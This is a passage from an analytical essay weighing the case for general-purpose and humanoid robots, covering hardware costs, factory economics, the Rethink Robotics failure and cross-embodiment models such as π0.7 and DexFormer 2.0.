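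Robot hardware has become cheaper. Levine told Patel that the research robot he used in 2014 cost $400,000, that the arms he bought for his Berkeley laboratory cost $30,000 each, and that Physical Intelligence now pays about $3,000 an arm. The 2014 machine was a complete mobile robot with two arms, so the fairer comparison is between the individual arms, whose price fell about tenfold. Levine credits larger production runs, better ways of building actuators, and software that tolerates less exact hardware. Only the last comes from AI. A robot maker gets cheaper chips whether or not anyone buys its robots, but the savings from large production runs depend on people buying many robots.

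Sutton's premise about computing has critics too. In *A Better Lesson*, a reply to Sutton from the same month, Brooks argues that Moore's law is breaking down. He cites computer architects who see the doubling time for computation on one chip growing from one year to twenty. He also notes that self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts for computing, while a human brain uses 20. At 2,500 watts, computing alone would drain a robot's hypothetical 2-kilowatt-hour battery in 48 minutes. Levine suggests moving some of the computing off the robot, which could use a large remote model when its internet connection is good and switch to what he calls a "dumber reactive mode" when it is poor. He expects outdoor robots that cannot rely on a connection to carry their own computers and cost more.

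AI companies have also made up for slower progress per chip by buying many more chips. In 2025 Brooks himself wrote that large language models were more proficient than anyone had expected them to be so soon, though he still considers their energy and server requirements a drawback.

A deeper difference between programs and bodies is that any general-purpose computer can run any program, given enough time and memory, but no body can do every physical task. Strength, stiffness, speed and reach trade off against one another. Agility Robotics, which has a commercial interest in general-purpose machines, says that forecasts of robot hardware becoming a commodity defined by its software go "too far". Industrial robots are better than people at machining metal, spot welding and fast pick-and-place work, all of which need exact positions at speed. People are better at moving over rough ground, assembly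 and other tasks that need a soft touch. The company argues that no software will close the gap between the two.

Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, thinks the bodies are already good enough. He told Quanta Magazine that today's hardware is "incredibly capable" when a person controls it remotely, and that people who blame it are making excuses. Both views can be right, since a robot can complete a task under remote control but still be too slow to be useful. Pulkit Agrawal, also at MIT, compares the problem to moving a chair with a car. A driver who goes slowly enough can push the chair into the right place without controlling the force of the push. That is partly why Atlas dances smoothly but handles car parts very slowly. Software can make up for a stiff, heavy arm, but the robot often has to work more slowly as a result. In the earlier break-even example, a robot working at half pace needed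 more than twice as many tasks to pay for itself.

Learned control also improves the specialized machines that a general-purpose body is supposed to replace. In fruit picking, adlrocha writes, the arm is simple and the hard part is finding a ripe strawberry behind a leaf in changing light, which learned vision now does. He reports that the number of fruit farms using autonomous harvesters rose from 950 in 2021 to more than 4,300 in 2024. These machines benefit from better AI while keeping a body made for one job. Step two of the hardware argument is therefore incomplete, because a specialized machine can learn even if its fixtures can't.

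A parallel from chess shows that a specialised system with a learned part can beat a more general learner while using less computing power. The 2025 essay *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* compares Leela, a program that taught itself from little more than the rules, with Stockfish, which combined a highly engineered search with hand-written criteria for evaluating positions. When Stockfish's developers replaced those criteria with a neural network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's largest, it overtook Leela at once, and it runs on a phone. This is only partly the limit on the bitter lesson that the essay takes it to be, because Stockfish kept search, one of Sutton's two general methods, and dropped the human judgement.

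The weak version is therefore most plausible for tasks that vary a lot and tolerate some imprecision. It seems much less plausible for welding or machining, where a specialised machine has a physical advantage and the work repeats often enough to pay for one.

### What people still build in

Brooks's main complaint in 2019 was that Sutton had counted only some of the human effort. Brooks argues that people who leave a problem to learning still use their ingenuity to design the network, choose the training method and label the data. His example is a vision network that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. A person would recognise the stop sign because it is red, but the network had no built-in way of recognising a colour under different lighting. He says that collecting enough labelled pictures to teach it this builds in knowledge just as much as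 programming it directly would. His "better lesson" is to compare solutions by everything they require, including human effort.

That advice applies well to robots. A factory that replaces a fixture with 500 recorded demonstrations moves some of the engineering into data collection rather than eliminating it. The switch makes sense only if the demonstrations are cheaper than the fixture or the robot can reuse them elsewhere.

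In 2025 Brooks took the argument further. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models are the great successes of learning from raw data, and he says that none of them really starts from raw data:

- For speech, engineers typically sample the sound thousands of times a second, boost the high frequencies that carry consonants, cut the signal into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each frame into frequency bands. Much of this comes from telephone engineers' work on what a listener needs in order to understand a voice.
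- For images, they arrange the camera's stream of numbers into a grid and use convolution, so that a cat in one corner counts as the same pattern as a cat in the middle. The design goes back to studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys.
- For language, a separate program first divides text into about 50,000 common words and word parts. Each then becomes a long list of numbers that reflects how it is used.

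Brooks concludes that learning succeeds when people have first worked out how to capture the right signal. He thinks that signal includes touch for dexterity, and nobody yet knows how to record and replay touch the way we do sound and pictures.

A good reply is that these front ends contain little human design, and less of it over time. Brooks agrees that leaving as much as possible to learning was critical in speech and vision, where researchers threw out explicit models of speech sounds, edges and shading. Sutton had already allowed for convolution in 2019. Since 2020, researchers have shown that vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn most of what convolution builds in, can match or beat convolutional networks given enough training images. Brooks's language example is even weaker, because he says a program learns both the word parts and their lists of numbers from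 text.

The front ends also serve every task in their field. The same sound processing works for a medical dictation and a pizza order. A robot hand with a good sense of touch would be general in the same way, so Brooks's argument, if correct, is a reason to build better hands and record their touch data, not a reason to build a separate machine for each job. The argument is a problem for his main target, companies that expect to reach human dexterity from video alone.

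One reader of his essay challenged him with a comparison to language models. Sceptics used to say that no machine could master language from text alone, because people learn words by connecting them to things and feelings. They were largely wrong, so the reader suggested that enough video might make up for missing touch. But the reader acknowledged that the internet already held a vast supply of text, while no comparable supply of data exists for dexterity.

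Roboticists still disagree about how much physics to build into their models. Frank Park, known for the textbook *Modern Robotics*, told Quanta Magazine that the design of vision-language-action models is "just all wrong" and that their replacements should make force and acceleration learnable at a foundational level. Tedrake favours large-scale data collection and large pretrained models. Agrawal's approach falls between the two, using simulation to teach humanoids to give way under contact instead of moving between fixed positions.

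### Substitutes for real experience

The methods that won in Sutton's examples had plenty of data to learn from. Go programs made their own by playing themselves, and speech and vision systems had large collections of recordings and images. Walking is like Go in this respect, because a simulator can generate as many falls as computing time allows. But for handling objects, an hour of teleoperation data takes a person and a robot an hour to collect, however cheap computing becomes.

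Companies are therefore looking for data that is easier to collect. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything* describes some firms that film people at work and others that have workers wear gloves or exoskeletons that make them move like robots. According to the RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation, hand-held recording devices can capture much more varied situations than teleoperation because they can be used outside the laboratory. The institute also says that simulation quickly produces very large datasets that match the chosen robot, though its physics is imperfect.

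Levine's essay *Sporks of AGI* argues against relying on such substitutes. People have to design the link between a substitute and the real robot, such as the physics in a simulator or the rules for turning a human grasp into a gripper's. What a model learns from the substitute transfers only where the two look alike to the model. More powerful models are better at telling them apart, so less transfers. Developers can hide the differences, but this also removes information the model needs to become more capable. Levine concludes that substitutes can supplement real robot data but not replace it. Sutton makes a similar argument about programs, that the parts people design by hand help at first but limit progress later.

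In his interview with Patel, Levine compares robots with trainee pilots, who learn well in a simulator because they know they will have to fly a real aircraft. A model trained on both simulated and real data has no such goal, and learns the simulator as a separate task, like a person getting good at a video game. He expects simulation to become more useful once models have a solid base of real experience, just as language models began to benefit from synthetic text after training on a great deal of real text. Robots could then use simulation to rehearse and compare options, but they would still need real-world data to learn anything new about the world.

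Some readers found the essay's argument obvious. One called it a tautology that the real thing is the best thing to train on, and said the useful question is how much of it a robot needs, since tennis players build most of their skill in drills. Levine replied that, of the people who thought his argument obvious, half had told him it was obviously right and half that it was obviously wrong.

An experiment in *Genie Sim 3.0* (2026) gives a partial answer. It adapted π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, to eight tasks using either simulated or real demonstrations, then tested the results on physical robots. Models trained on 500 real demonstrations did better than models trained on 500 simulated ones. But models trained on between 500 and 1,500 simulated demonstrations averaged 0.83 on the real tasks, against 0.75 for those trained on 500 real ones. At least on those tasks, more simulated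 demonstrations could make up for their lower quality. The result fits Levine's view that substitutes work on top of real experience, because π0.5 had already learned from real robots before either kind of demonstration was added. It is also evidence against the view that substitutes are useless.

If Levine is right, the scarce resource in robotics is real experience, and he says he wants cheap robots mainly because more robots would produce more data. He also has a commercial interest in this view, since Physical Intelligence's strategy depends on data from many kinds of real robots. Robotics has yet to show the steady returns that now justify huge spending on language models. A guest from Physical Intelligence told The Peterman Post that the field is still establishing its basic technologies, and that people should not expect models to get bigger and more powerful each month along a predictable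 curve.

His argument is awkward for humanoid makers in particular, because video of people is also a substitute. One reader disagreed on this point, writing that a human hand is closer to a five-fingered robot hand than a two-fingered gripper is, so for a humanoid with dexterous hands, gripper data would be the poorer substitute.

### Is the human shape itself built-in knowledge?

Sutton's essay poses a problem for the strong version. He describes the successes of search and learning as victories over "a favored, human-centric approach". Chess researchers who lost to brute-force search complained that people did not play that way. A company that gives its robot two arms, two legs and five fingers on each hand because people have them may be making the same mistake. The human body evolved with muscle and bone, so an engineer has no reason to expect that the best design for motors and gears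 will look like a person. A robot can have wheels, a camera in its palm or a third arm.

Levine told Patel that robots are more like cars or bulldozers than the mechanical people we tend to imagine. They could be tiny or 100 feet tall, he said. He is looking for the "minimal package" a useful robot needs, and considers even the number of fingers an open question. Once capable AI can run on any robot, he expects designers to find the best hardware for each niche rather than one ultimate machine.

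A reader of Brooks's 2019 reply sensibly suggested that built-in knowledge should rule out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. Some parts of the human form pass this test. For example, a robot narrow enough to fit through a doorway gives up little that it would need indoors. Legs are harder to defend on a flat warehouse floor because they rule out wheels.

Supporters of humanoids can reply that they copy the human shape to gain access to human workplaces and human training data, as RethinkX and Figure both argue, and not because they think it is the best way to move. On this view, the human shape is useful in the way a standard plug is, because it fits what already exists, even if it isn't elegant engineering.

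I think there is a fair defence against the charge that humanoid designers are repeating the mistake of chess researchers, who built their own ideas about how to play into their programs. A humanoid is shaped to fit places built for people, and the width of a doorway is a fact about buildings that doesn't depend on any theory of how a robot should move.

 

With that defence, the case for the human shape rests on how much access and data it provides, which people can measure, and no longer on the bitter lesson. If anything, Sutton's pattern suggests how the advantage would end. He writes that built-in human knowledge always helps in the short term but later reaches a plateau. RethinkX forecasts that humanoids will lead for a decade or so before other shapes return, which fits that pattern closely.

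## The case that general-purpose bodies are too early for industry

A humanoid's ability to work in places built for people is worth money to a manufacturer only where a simpler machine can't do the job. Sceptics think a simpler machine can do most industrial jobs, and that a factory buying a humanoid today gives up speed and reliability for flexibility it will rarely use. Few of them say general-purpose robots will never work.

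### What factories pay for

A production line usually does the same few things for months or years. Its owner knows the part, its position and the required pace in advance, so a robot's ability to handle something new is worth little. The owner cares about how many good parts come out each hour, how precisely the robot repeats its movements and how rarely it stops. In a 2025 position paper, the International Federation of Robotics concluded that humanoids will not compete with traditional industrial robots on speed, precision, reliability or repeatability.

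Stoppages are expensive because the stations on a line depend on one another. Suppose ten stations work in sequence with no stock between them, and each runs 99% of the time. If they stop independently, the whole line runs about 90% of the time. If one station is replaced with a robot that runs 90% of the time, that figure drops to about 82%.

Gartner (2026), a business research firm, says most companies should choose robots by throughput per dollar. The same comparison, turned upside down, gives the cost of each correctly handled item:

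$$\text{cost per item} = \frac{K}{r\,h\,u\,y}$$

Here *K* is the robot's yearly cost, *r* is the number of items it handles per working hour, *h* is the hours scheduled in a year, *u* is the share of those hours it works, and *y* is the share of items it handles correctly. A hypothetical humanoid might cost twice as much a year as a special-purpose machine, work half as fast, and run 80% of the time instead of 95%. Because these disadvantages multiply, each item would cost 4.75 times as much, even if the humanoid were just as accurate.

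Gartner says humanoids now cost several times more than what it calls polyfunctional robots, which it prefers, and deliver less throughput and uptime. A polyfunctional robot could be a wheeled base with a telescopic arm that can move boxes, pick cases, scan stock and carry out inspections. Such a machine is also fairly general-purpose, so Gartner objects to the human shape more than to generality.

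### Changing the task instead of the robot

Engineers have often automated work without copying how people do it. A dishwasher sprays hot water over racked plates in a closed box instead of holding each plate and wiping it with a sponge. A person still loads it, which is the hard part for a machine. A conveyor removes the need for walking and carrying.

Brooks points out that in shipping, soft packaging and the suction cups that lift it developed together. Suction is now the easiest and fastest way to pick up the soft packages delivered to homes, so a five-fingered hand would offer no advantage there.

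One job that humanoids do today looks suited to a simpler machine. At a South Carolina plant owned by the bearing maker Schaeffler, Agility's legged Digit carries 25-pound (11-kilogram) baskets of components from a stamping press to an industrial washing machine. Digit works inside a Plexiglas cage, according to the trade publication IIoT World. A sceptic would ask why the plant doesn't install a short conveyor. The answer depends on what else has to pass between the two machines and how long the plant will keep this layout. Schaeffler's choice is some evidence that a conveyor wasn't the obvious solution, though companies also pay for trials to learn about a new technology.

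Brooks argues that humanoid makers have made their problem much harder than necessary. Their selling point is that the customer doesn't have to change anything, so the robot must handle objects as well as the worker it replaces. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, disagrees, and told the Deccan Herald that a general-purpose robot can be valuable without human-level dexterity. The Schaeffler job supports his view, since carrying a basket takes very little dexterity.

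But this reply weakens the case for the human shape. A simpler machine can often do the jobs that need the least dexterity. And if the customer provides standard baskets and clear lanes to help the humanoid, those changes will usually help a wheeled robot too.

### Legs on a flat floor

Factories and warehouses mostly have flat floors, because people move heavy goods across them on carts and forklifts. Many other buildings designed for people also suit wheels. A 2025 study of robotics investment by the business publication Colossus points out that hospitals and hotels have wide doorways and lifts for disabled people, including wheelchair users, and that robots can use them too.

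On such floors, legs add motors, joints and a constant need for power. Tinelli's *Robots That Work* cites a version of Unitree's G1 with a humanoid torso on wheels, which runs for six hours on a charge, three times as long as the legged version.

Legs also add parts that can break. Velagapudi told Understanding AI (2026) that after some time at work, several Digits began to collapse whenever they crouched. A circuit board in the leg had flexed over thousands of steps, until crouching disconnected a cable and standing up pushed it back in. Agility found the fault, but a wheeled robot would not have had it. A legged robot that falls can also hurt someone.

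Tinelli suspects that investors like legs because a very large fund has to place a lot of money quickly, and few companies can claim all human physical work as their market. A claim that big can justify a valuation of billions before the company has shipped a product. He suggests that legged humanoids are better at attracting investment, while wheeled ones are better at earning revenue. This is a guess about motives, and he acknowledges that wheeled robots attract investors too. One of his examples, Sunday Robotics, raised $35 million.

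### The commercial record

Colossus finds that only two forms of robot, the industrial arm and the robot vacuum cleaner, have reached broad commercial use. Over the previous decade, venture investors had put $26 billion into American companies trying to bring robots to new markets. Many robots left the laboratory, but few got far past pilot testing.

The robot vacuum cleaner is a modest machine that succeeded. The first Roomba, in 2002, cost $199, less than a tenth of what competitors charged. It used simple sensors and moved at random instead of mapping the room. Its maker, iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, sold a million within two years. Later home robots at around $1,000, such as Amazon's Astro, offered games, video calls and home monitoring, but were no better at these than smart speakers and security cameras.

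This finding depends on what counts as "broad". Colossus also counts about 80,000 new warehouse robots a year, many of them self-driving carts, but considers that market only about 5% penetrated. The carts could reasonably be added to the list because they already sell in large numbers. They are specialised machines too, so adding them would support the sceptics' case.

Many of the robots that failed had specialised bodies, so the record favours such bodies less than it first appears to. HelpMate, a hospital delivery robot that got its first paying customer in 1991, resembled a refrigerator on wheels. Its maker went public in 1997 with about 100 robots, and a later owner discontinued them. By 2019, more than a dozen start-ups had raised $1 billion for pavement delivery robots, most of which were essentially coolers on wheels. The pandemic then emptied the pavements and sharply increased demand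 for food delivery, but these robots have made less than 0.1% of food deliveries since.

Colossus blames the software for these failures. HelpMate followed more than 1,600 hand-written rules, which people had to update whenever it made a mistake. The delivery robots met dogs, pushchairs and people in wheelchairs on pavements, in many different combinations. Robots have done well where their surroundings are predictable, or where they can ignore most of what is around them, as a Roomba does. This is a reason for caution about sending humanoids into homes, but it doesn't show that their bodies are the problem.

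### What happened to Rethink Robotics

The closest precedent for an industrial humanoid is Baxter, from Rethink Robotics, which Brooks co-founded in 2008. Baxter went on sale in 2012 and had a head, a torso and two arms, but no legs. A factory worker could teach it a new job without a programmer and stand next to it without a safety cage. Sawyer, a one-armed version, followed in 2015.

Rethink Robotics raised about $150 million and closed on 3 October 2018. Crowe (2018), in *Inside the Rethink Robotics shutdown*, reports that it had sold more than 1,000 robots by September 2015, a good portion of them to universities. Brooks puts the eventual total for both models in the thousands. Universal Robots, a Danish competitor whose single arms looked much like ordinary industrial ones, had sold more than 8,000 by the end of 2015, and its total had reached 25,000 one month before Rethink closed.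 One Californian distributor sold no Rethink robots in its first 12 months. After switching to Universal, it sold one in the first week and 18 in the first year.

Much of the trouble came from the joints. Rethink used series elastic actuators, which put a spring between each motor and the joint it drove. The spring softened collisions with people, and the robot could measure force from how far the spring stretched. The design also let Rethink use cheaper motors and gears. Sawyer sold for about $26,000 with accessories, while Universal's arms started closer to $50,000, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Rise and Fall of Rethink Robotics*.

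But a springy arm is hard to position exactly. Rapid-Line, a metal fabricator in Michigan, bought two Baxters to load and unload its machine tools. The robots missed their target positions, and staff spent a lot of time troubleshooting. Rethink couldn't remove the springs because the whole design depended on them.

Paul Maeder, an early investor who sat on Rethink's board, gives another explanation, which should worry humanoid makers more. Manufacturers seldom moved their production lines, he told ASME, so they cared little about how quickly they could retrain a robot, and they didn't know what to do with the second arm. In terms of the earlier break-even formula, Rethink had lowered the cost of adaptation, but its customers rarely needed to adapt their robots.

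Brooks saw the risk in 2012, when he said it was unknown whether customers would accept ease of teaching as an important measure. He now argues that the design was too different from what they were used to. Rethink closed when it was short of cash and its preferred acquirer, a Chinese company, backed out for fear that American regulators would object.

But the winner, Universal, also sold a general-purpose product, a standard arm to which customers could add whatever gripper, camera or sensor a job required. Factories were willing to buy a general machine if it was accurate and they could fit a special tool to the end.

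### What has to come first

Industry analysts mostly treat the use of humanoid robots in industry as a question of timing. *Humanoid robots: Crossing the chasm from concept to commercial reality*, by the consultancy McKinsey, lists four conditions for moving from pilots to large-scale use.

| Condition | McKinsey's account of current humanoids | What large-scale use requires |
|---|---|---|
| Safety without fences | Work partly separated from people; safety standard still in development | Certified operation among people |
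| Uptime | 2 to 4 hours per charge | A shift of 8 to 12 hours with minimal interruption |
| Dexterity and mobility | Simple grasps; reliable only in controlled conditions | Better hands, touch sensing and learning |
| Cost | $150,000 to $500,000 per prototype | $20,000 to $50,000 per robot |

McKinsey ranks safety first, because without it a robot can't leave its controlled zone, and uptime second, because it affects the return on the purchase most. Dexterity comes third. McKinsey agrees with Velagapudi that early jobs such as moving containers require little dexterity, though better hands would let robots do more kinds of work.

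Some robots already come close to meeting one or another of the four conditions, but the hard part is meeting them all with one machine. Unitree has sold humanoids for under $10,000, but McKinsey says they have limited safety features and can carry almost nothing. Schaeffler's Digit covers eight hours a day with a break to recharge, but it works in a cage.

McKinsey (2026) repeated the list in July and still described large humanoid workforces as a distant promise. But Christian Jansen, one of its consultants, expects that by 2040 robots will be able to change tasks within hours by watching others do them.

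The International Federation of Robotics expects humanoids to complement existing robots rather than replace them, and to suit complex tasks that are hard to program in the usual way. It acknowledges that a general-purpose humanoid could have an advantage in places designed around the human body. According to a Foundry Trade Journal account of the federation's position paper, humanoids built for a dedicated purpose are much closer to deployment than general-purpose ones. The federation represents an industry that earns most of its money from conventional robots, so it has a commercial interest in being cautious about humanoids.

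Its *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* sets two standards. Humanoids that compete with traditional automation have to match its cycle times (how long each repetition of a job takes), energy use and maintenance costs. Those that fill labour shortages have to match human dexterity and productivity. The human standard is more relevant to most humanoid makers, because they mainly target work that people still do.

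In the most specific forecast, Gartner expects fewer than 100 companies to move humanoid robots beyond experimental trials through 2028, and fewer than 20 to use them in live production in manufacturing and supply chains. It expects most of those to keep the robots in tightly controlled settings. Gartner recommends humanoids only to companies with a high tolerance for risk.

The forecast counts companies, though, so a few carmakers with thousands of humanoids each would not contradict it. Rising shipments don't contradict it either. China Economic Net's *IFToMM President Notes China's Enormous Robot Innovation* (2026) cites an industry report that China shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, or 97% of the world total, but we can't tell from those figures how many went to work on a production line.

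### Humanoids in name

Brooks expects plenty of humanoid robots by about 2040, but he thinks the meaning of "humanoid" will have changed. He forecasts that the robots will first have two wheels instead of feet, and later perhaps more. Some will have one arm and others two or three. A few hands will have five fingers, but many will be parallel-jaw grippers and some will be suction cups. Some robots may have cameras in their hands, or low on the body to view the ground. He expects people to use "humanoid" for all of these designs, even though they will be built for many different specialised jobs.

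He has seen the meanings of words shift like this before. "Flying car" used to mean a vehicle that could also drive on roads, but now it usually means an electric aircraft that doesn't drive on roads at all. "Self-driving" once meant that nobody controlled the car, even remotely, but the self-driving cars now on the road have remote staff who sometimes step in.

If Brooks is right, sales of "humanoids" could soar while the human shape disappears, so both sides will be able to claim victory. A fairer test would be whether one model sells into many kinds of work without mechanical changes. Investors in today's two-legged designs would gain little from a boom in three-armed robots on wheels. Brooks has a commercial interest in wheels. He says venture capitalists have asked him why he bothers with them, since they expect humanoids to take over most human jobs within two years.

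### Short runs, old buildings and better software

The best reply to the sceptics is that redesigning a task also costs money. Understanding AI reports that the price of a robot has historically been well under half the total cost of putting it to work, so a $50,000 arm would mean a project costing well over $100,000. That is a lot for a workshop that will make a part for only six weeks. Bain's *Humanoid Robots at Work* also includes the savings from having to rebuild less of an existing site for humanoids. McKinsey agrees that the human shape helps in older buildings, and says it also helps in hazardous plants where an inspector has to use stairs and catwalks.

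Supporters can also say that past failures came before modern learned control. This is a good answer to the example of HelpMate, with its 1,600 rules, but it explains only part of what went wrong at Rethink. Rethink bet that sensing and software could make up for cheap, imprecise joints, which is close to what Levine now says AI makes possible. A Baxter that could see and correct its errors might have stopped missing its marks, but better control would not have made customers change their production lines more often.

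Retraining is getting quicker. Colossus describes robots that needed 300 to 400 demonstrations to learn to flip a pancake. In August 2026, the start-up Generalist announced a model that could complete a new task after one human demonstration. Skild AI soon reported the same from a single video, for tasks of up to ten minutes. If these models work as well in customers' workplaces, short production runs will benefit first.

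Robots already at work have so far done a narrow range of jobs. Understanding AI's reporter watched a robot from the Chinese company Galbot take boxes from the shelves of a pharmaceutical warehouse, at about 40 seconds each. Galbot says newer installations are twice as fast, and that each new product takes five minutes of training. At that rate, a catalogue of 5,000 products would need more than 400 hours. Companies choose jobs like this because they vary too much for conventional automation but not too much for current AI. Many involve moving fairly rigid objects, turning packages to face the right way, packing boxes or folding clothes, none of which requires legs.

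The sceptics' argument is strong for welding, machining and other high-volume, repetitive work, and for carrying goods along fixed routes over flat floors. It is much weaker for short runs of varied work and for old or hazardous sites with stairs, though even there a pair of arms on wheels will often be enough.

Both arguments leave out much assembly work. Specialized machines haven't taken it over, so humanoids would have to compete with people, who are dexterous and learn quickly. Mikell Taylor, head of robotics strategy at General Motors, told McKinsey that she expects assembly-line work to remain heavily manual for a long time.

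## The case for one general model in many kinds of body

Welding, carrying boxes and inspecting a catwalk need different bodies but may not need different software. This is the basis for a third position, that the model should be general-purpose rather than the body. One trained model would run a fixed arm in one plant, a wheeled robot in another and a legged humanoid where there are stairs, and each customer would buy the cheapest body able to do the job.

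In *The Physical Intelligence Layer*, a post from February 2026, Physical Intelligence predicts that general-purpose models "will enable a Cambrian explosion of robotics applications". In the Cambrian explosion, more than 500 million years ago, most of the main animal body plans first appeared in the fossil record. The comparison fits Levine's forecast of different hardware for each niche. Today, a start-up building a laundry robot has to develop both the machine and its control software. If it could license the software, it would only need a machine good enough for laundry.

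Google DeepMind and Skild AI are also pursuing a single model that can control many kinds of body. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its Gemini Robotics 1.5 model could do some tasks on Apollo, a humanoid from the American company Apptronik, after learning them only on a pair of tabletop arms. Skild AI also wants its model to run four-legged robots. Skild AI and Physical Intelligence sell models, so they have a commercial interest in bodies being interchangeable, just as Figure has one in one kind of body prevailing.

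A model maker can also train on data from robots of every shape, while a humanoid maker that trains only on its own fleet has to wait for that fleet to grow. Ai and colleagues have some evidence that variety in training data matters. They retrained π0.7 without the fifth of its robot data that covered the widest range of tasks. On short tasks it hadn't been trained on, this version did much worse than one retrained without a random fifth. But that experiment varied the tasks, and the case for many bodies also depends on skills carrying over from one body to another.

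### How a model moves between bodies

Cross-embodiment learning means training one model on data from several kinds of robot so that skills carry over between them. Perception is the easiest to share. A mug looks much the same from a camera on a fixed arm as from one on a humanoid's head, and "put the mug in the sink" is the same instruction for both robots.

Amazon's new robot model is mainly for perception. Le Monde Informatique's *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique* (2026) describes the 62-billion-parameter model, which Amazon introduced in December 2026. Besides text and images, FAR-1 handles depth maps, which give the distance to each point in a scene, and masks, which mark the outline of each object. Robot developers have often needed a separate program for each of these. FAR-1 scored 58.1 at outlining objects from a written description, against 54.1 for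 SAM 3, a specialised model from Meta. It can also predict future images of a scene and give a short answer to a new camera image in under 200 milliseconds.

These outputs describe a scene or predict how it will change. They are not motor commands, so a developer still has to connect FAR-1 to a robot body. Amazon presents the model as a base for building navigation and object-handling systems, so it is not a controller for humanoids or any other particular kind of robot.

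Movement is harder to share because robots have different numbers of joints, and turning the third joint by ten degrees might lift the hand on one arm and swing it sideways on another. One solution is to have the model specify where the gripper should go and have conventional software calculate the joint angles. π0.7 can produce either gripper positions or joint angles, depending on a label in its prompt. When Ai and colleagues compared the two methods on their earlier models, they found no clear difference, even though gripper positions describe the same place in space whatever the arm. They used joint angles for their transfer experiments.

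Another solution works like a standard form with some boxes left blank. *DexFormer 2.0* (2026) describes a grasping controller with 29 slots, seven for the joints of an arm and 22 for those of a hand. For a robot with fewer joints, the unused slots are set to zero:

$$\mu_t = v_e \odot f_\theta(c_t)$$

Here *c* summarises the current scene and the last 16 steps of movement, and *f* is the network, which outputs a movement for all 29 slots. The list *v* has a one for each joint the robot has and a zero for each one it lacks, so multiplying by *v* removes the movements of missing joints. The network also receives 16 numbers about each joint, including its axis, its limits and where it attaches. These numbers give the network some basis for using a joint it has never controlled.

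Engineers still have to adapt the system to each robot by placing the cameras, matching the model's outputs to the robot's motors and allowing for differences in timing. π0.7, for example, plans 50 steps of movement at a time. That covers one second on most of Physical Intelligence's robots but two and a half seconds on its UR5e industrial arms, which take fewer steps per second. If the model still performs badly, its developers can post-train it.

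### Folding shirts with different arms

Physical Intelligence released its π0.7 model in April 2026. Ai and colleagues tested it on mobile robots with two arms, on lightweight arms fixed beside a table, and on the UR5e arm from Universal Robots. All of these robots had parallel-jaw grippers instead of human-like hands, and none had legs. The experiments are therefore evidence for the general model, but they provide little evidence about how well it would control a humanoid.

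In one experiment, π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of UR5e arms. The developers had collected folding data mostly on lightweight arms and none on the UR5e, which is longer and much heavier. The UR5e arms also stood at the sides of the table instead of along one edge. π0.7 succeeded in 80% of attempts.

Ten of the company's operators tried the same task by remote control. They averaged 375 hours of practice across its robots and ranked in the top 2% of its operators, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e, and they had no warm-up. They succeeded 80.6% of the time. On a measure that gives credit for partial progress, they scored 90.9% and the model 85.6%.

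This is a fair comparison between newcomers to that combination of task and robot, but it doesn't show that π0.7 folds as well as someone who has practised on the UR5e. The operators made only 30 attempts in total, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points.

The model adapted its movements to the robot instead of only copying those in its training data. Operators of the lightweight arms often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it, but on the UR5e, π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suited the position of the larger arms. To put a shirt in a bag, operators of the lightweight robot had used one arm to hold the bag open. A single UR5e could reach high enough to put the shirt in without a second arm.

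Part of the success came from a separate image model with 14 billion parameters. It uses the current camera views to generate pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, which π0.7 uses as a goal. Ai and colleagues think the pictures help by showing what kind of grasp and cloth arrangement would be reasonable for the new robot. Generating one set takes 1.25 seconds on four H100s, which are powerful data-centre chips. π0.7 itself runs on a fifth H100, so a cheap robot would need a good connection to expensive computers.

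Transfer between robots has improved quickly. π0.5, released a year before π0.7, already did well at setting a table on a new kind of robot when the training data for that task came from several other kinds. But it did very badly at putting a bag in a backpack on the lightweight robot when the only examples came from the UR5e. π0.7 did that task well, and it clearly beat both its predecessors at bagging a shirt, where the skill had to transfer from two small arms to one large one.

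Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60–80% for unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar pairings of task and robot, while rates for familiar tasks often exceed 90%. Even 80% would be too low for most production lines, though starting there could greatly reduce the data collection needed to reach a higher rate. The researchers acknowledge that their dataset is too large and varied for them to be sure which skills are completely new. π0.7 had already trained on other tasks with the UR5e arms, so the experiment shows that it can combine a known robot with a known task. The experiment did not test a newly designed robot, which some customers would want to use.

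### Hands the model has never used

*DexFormer 2.0*, from November 2026, tests both situations with multi-fingered hands instead of simple grippers. Its developers combined four arms and six hands to make 24 simulated robots, then trained one controller on 18 of them and kept the other six for testing. An attempt succeeded if the robot picked up an object and kept it within 5 centimetres of a target position for the last half-second.

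| Simulated robot | Average success |
|---|---|
| Pairings used in training | 89% |
| New pairings of familiar arms and hands | 51% |
| Familiar arms with unfamiliar hands | 17% |
| Familiar arms with unfamiliar parallel-jaw grippers | 12% |

The result for unfamiliar hands is an average across four models of hand on four arms, and individual combinations ranged from 5% to 41%. The grippers required a workaround in which the controller operated an imaginary hand, and the real gripper opened and closed with the distance between that hand's thumb and index finger.

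A small test with a physical arm showed a similar drop. The developers trained camera-based versions of the controller in simulation and tried each on five objects, five times per object. The robot with a pairing of arm and hand that the original controller had trained on put the object in a basket in 23 of 25 attempts. The other robot, whose pairing was new to the original controller, succeeded in 17 of 25.

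These figures are much worse than *MimicAll*'s for whole-body movement on new variants of familiar humanoids. One likely reason is that a small difference in a finger's length or angle changes where it touches an object, and an error of a few millimetres can make the object slip.

But 17% may be a poor guide to how future models will perform. The controller had no chance to practise with the new hands, and six hands is a very small sample from which to learn about hands in general. Greater variety in training also helped. The developers trained versions of the controller on 6, 12 and 18 pairings of arm and hand, with the same total amount of practice and with every arm and hand included each time. Success on the same six new pairings rose from almost zero to 6% and then to 51%. Nobody knows yet whether training on more kinds of hand would similarly improve success with unfamiliar ones. If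 it did, the best model would probably belong to whoever had data from the most hands, and the model makers are betting on that.

### The work behind a success rate

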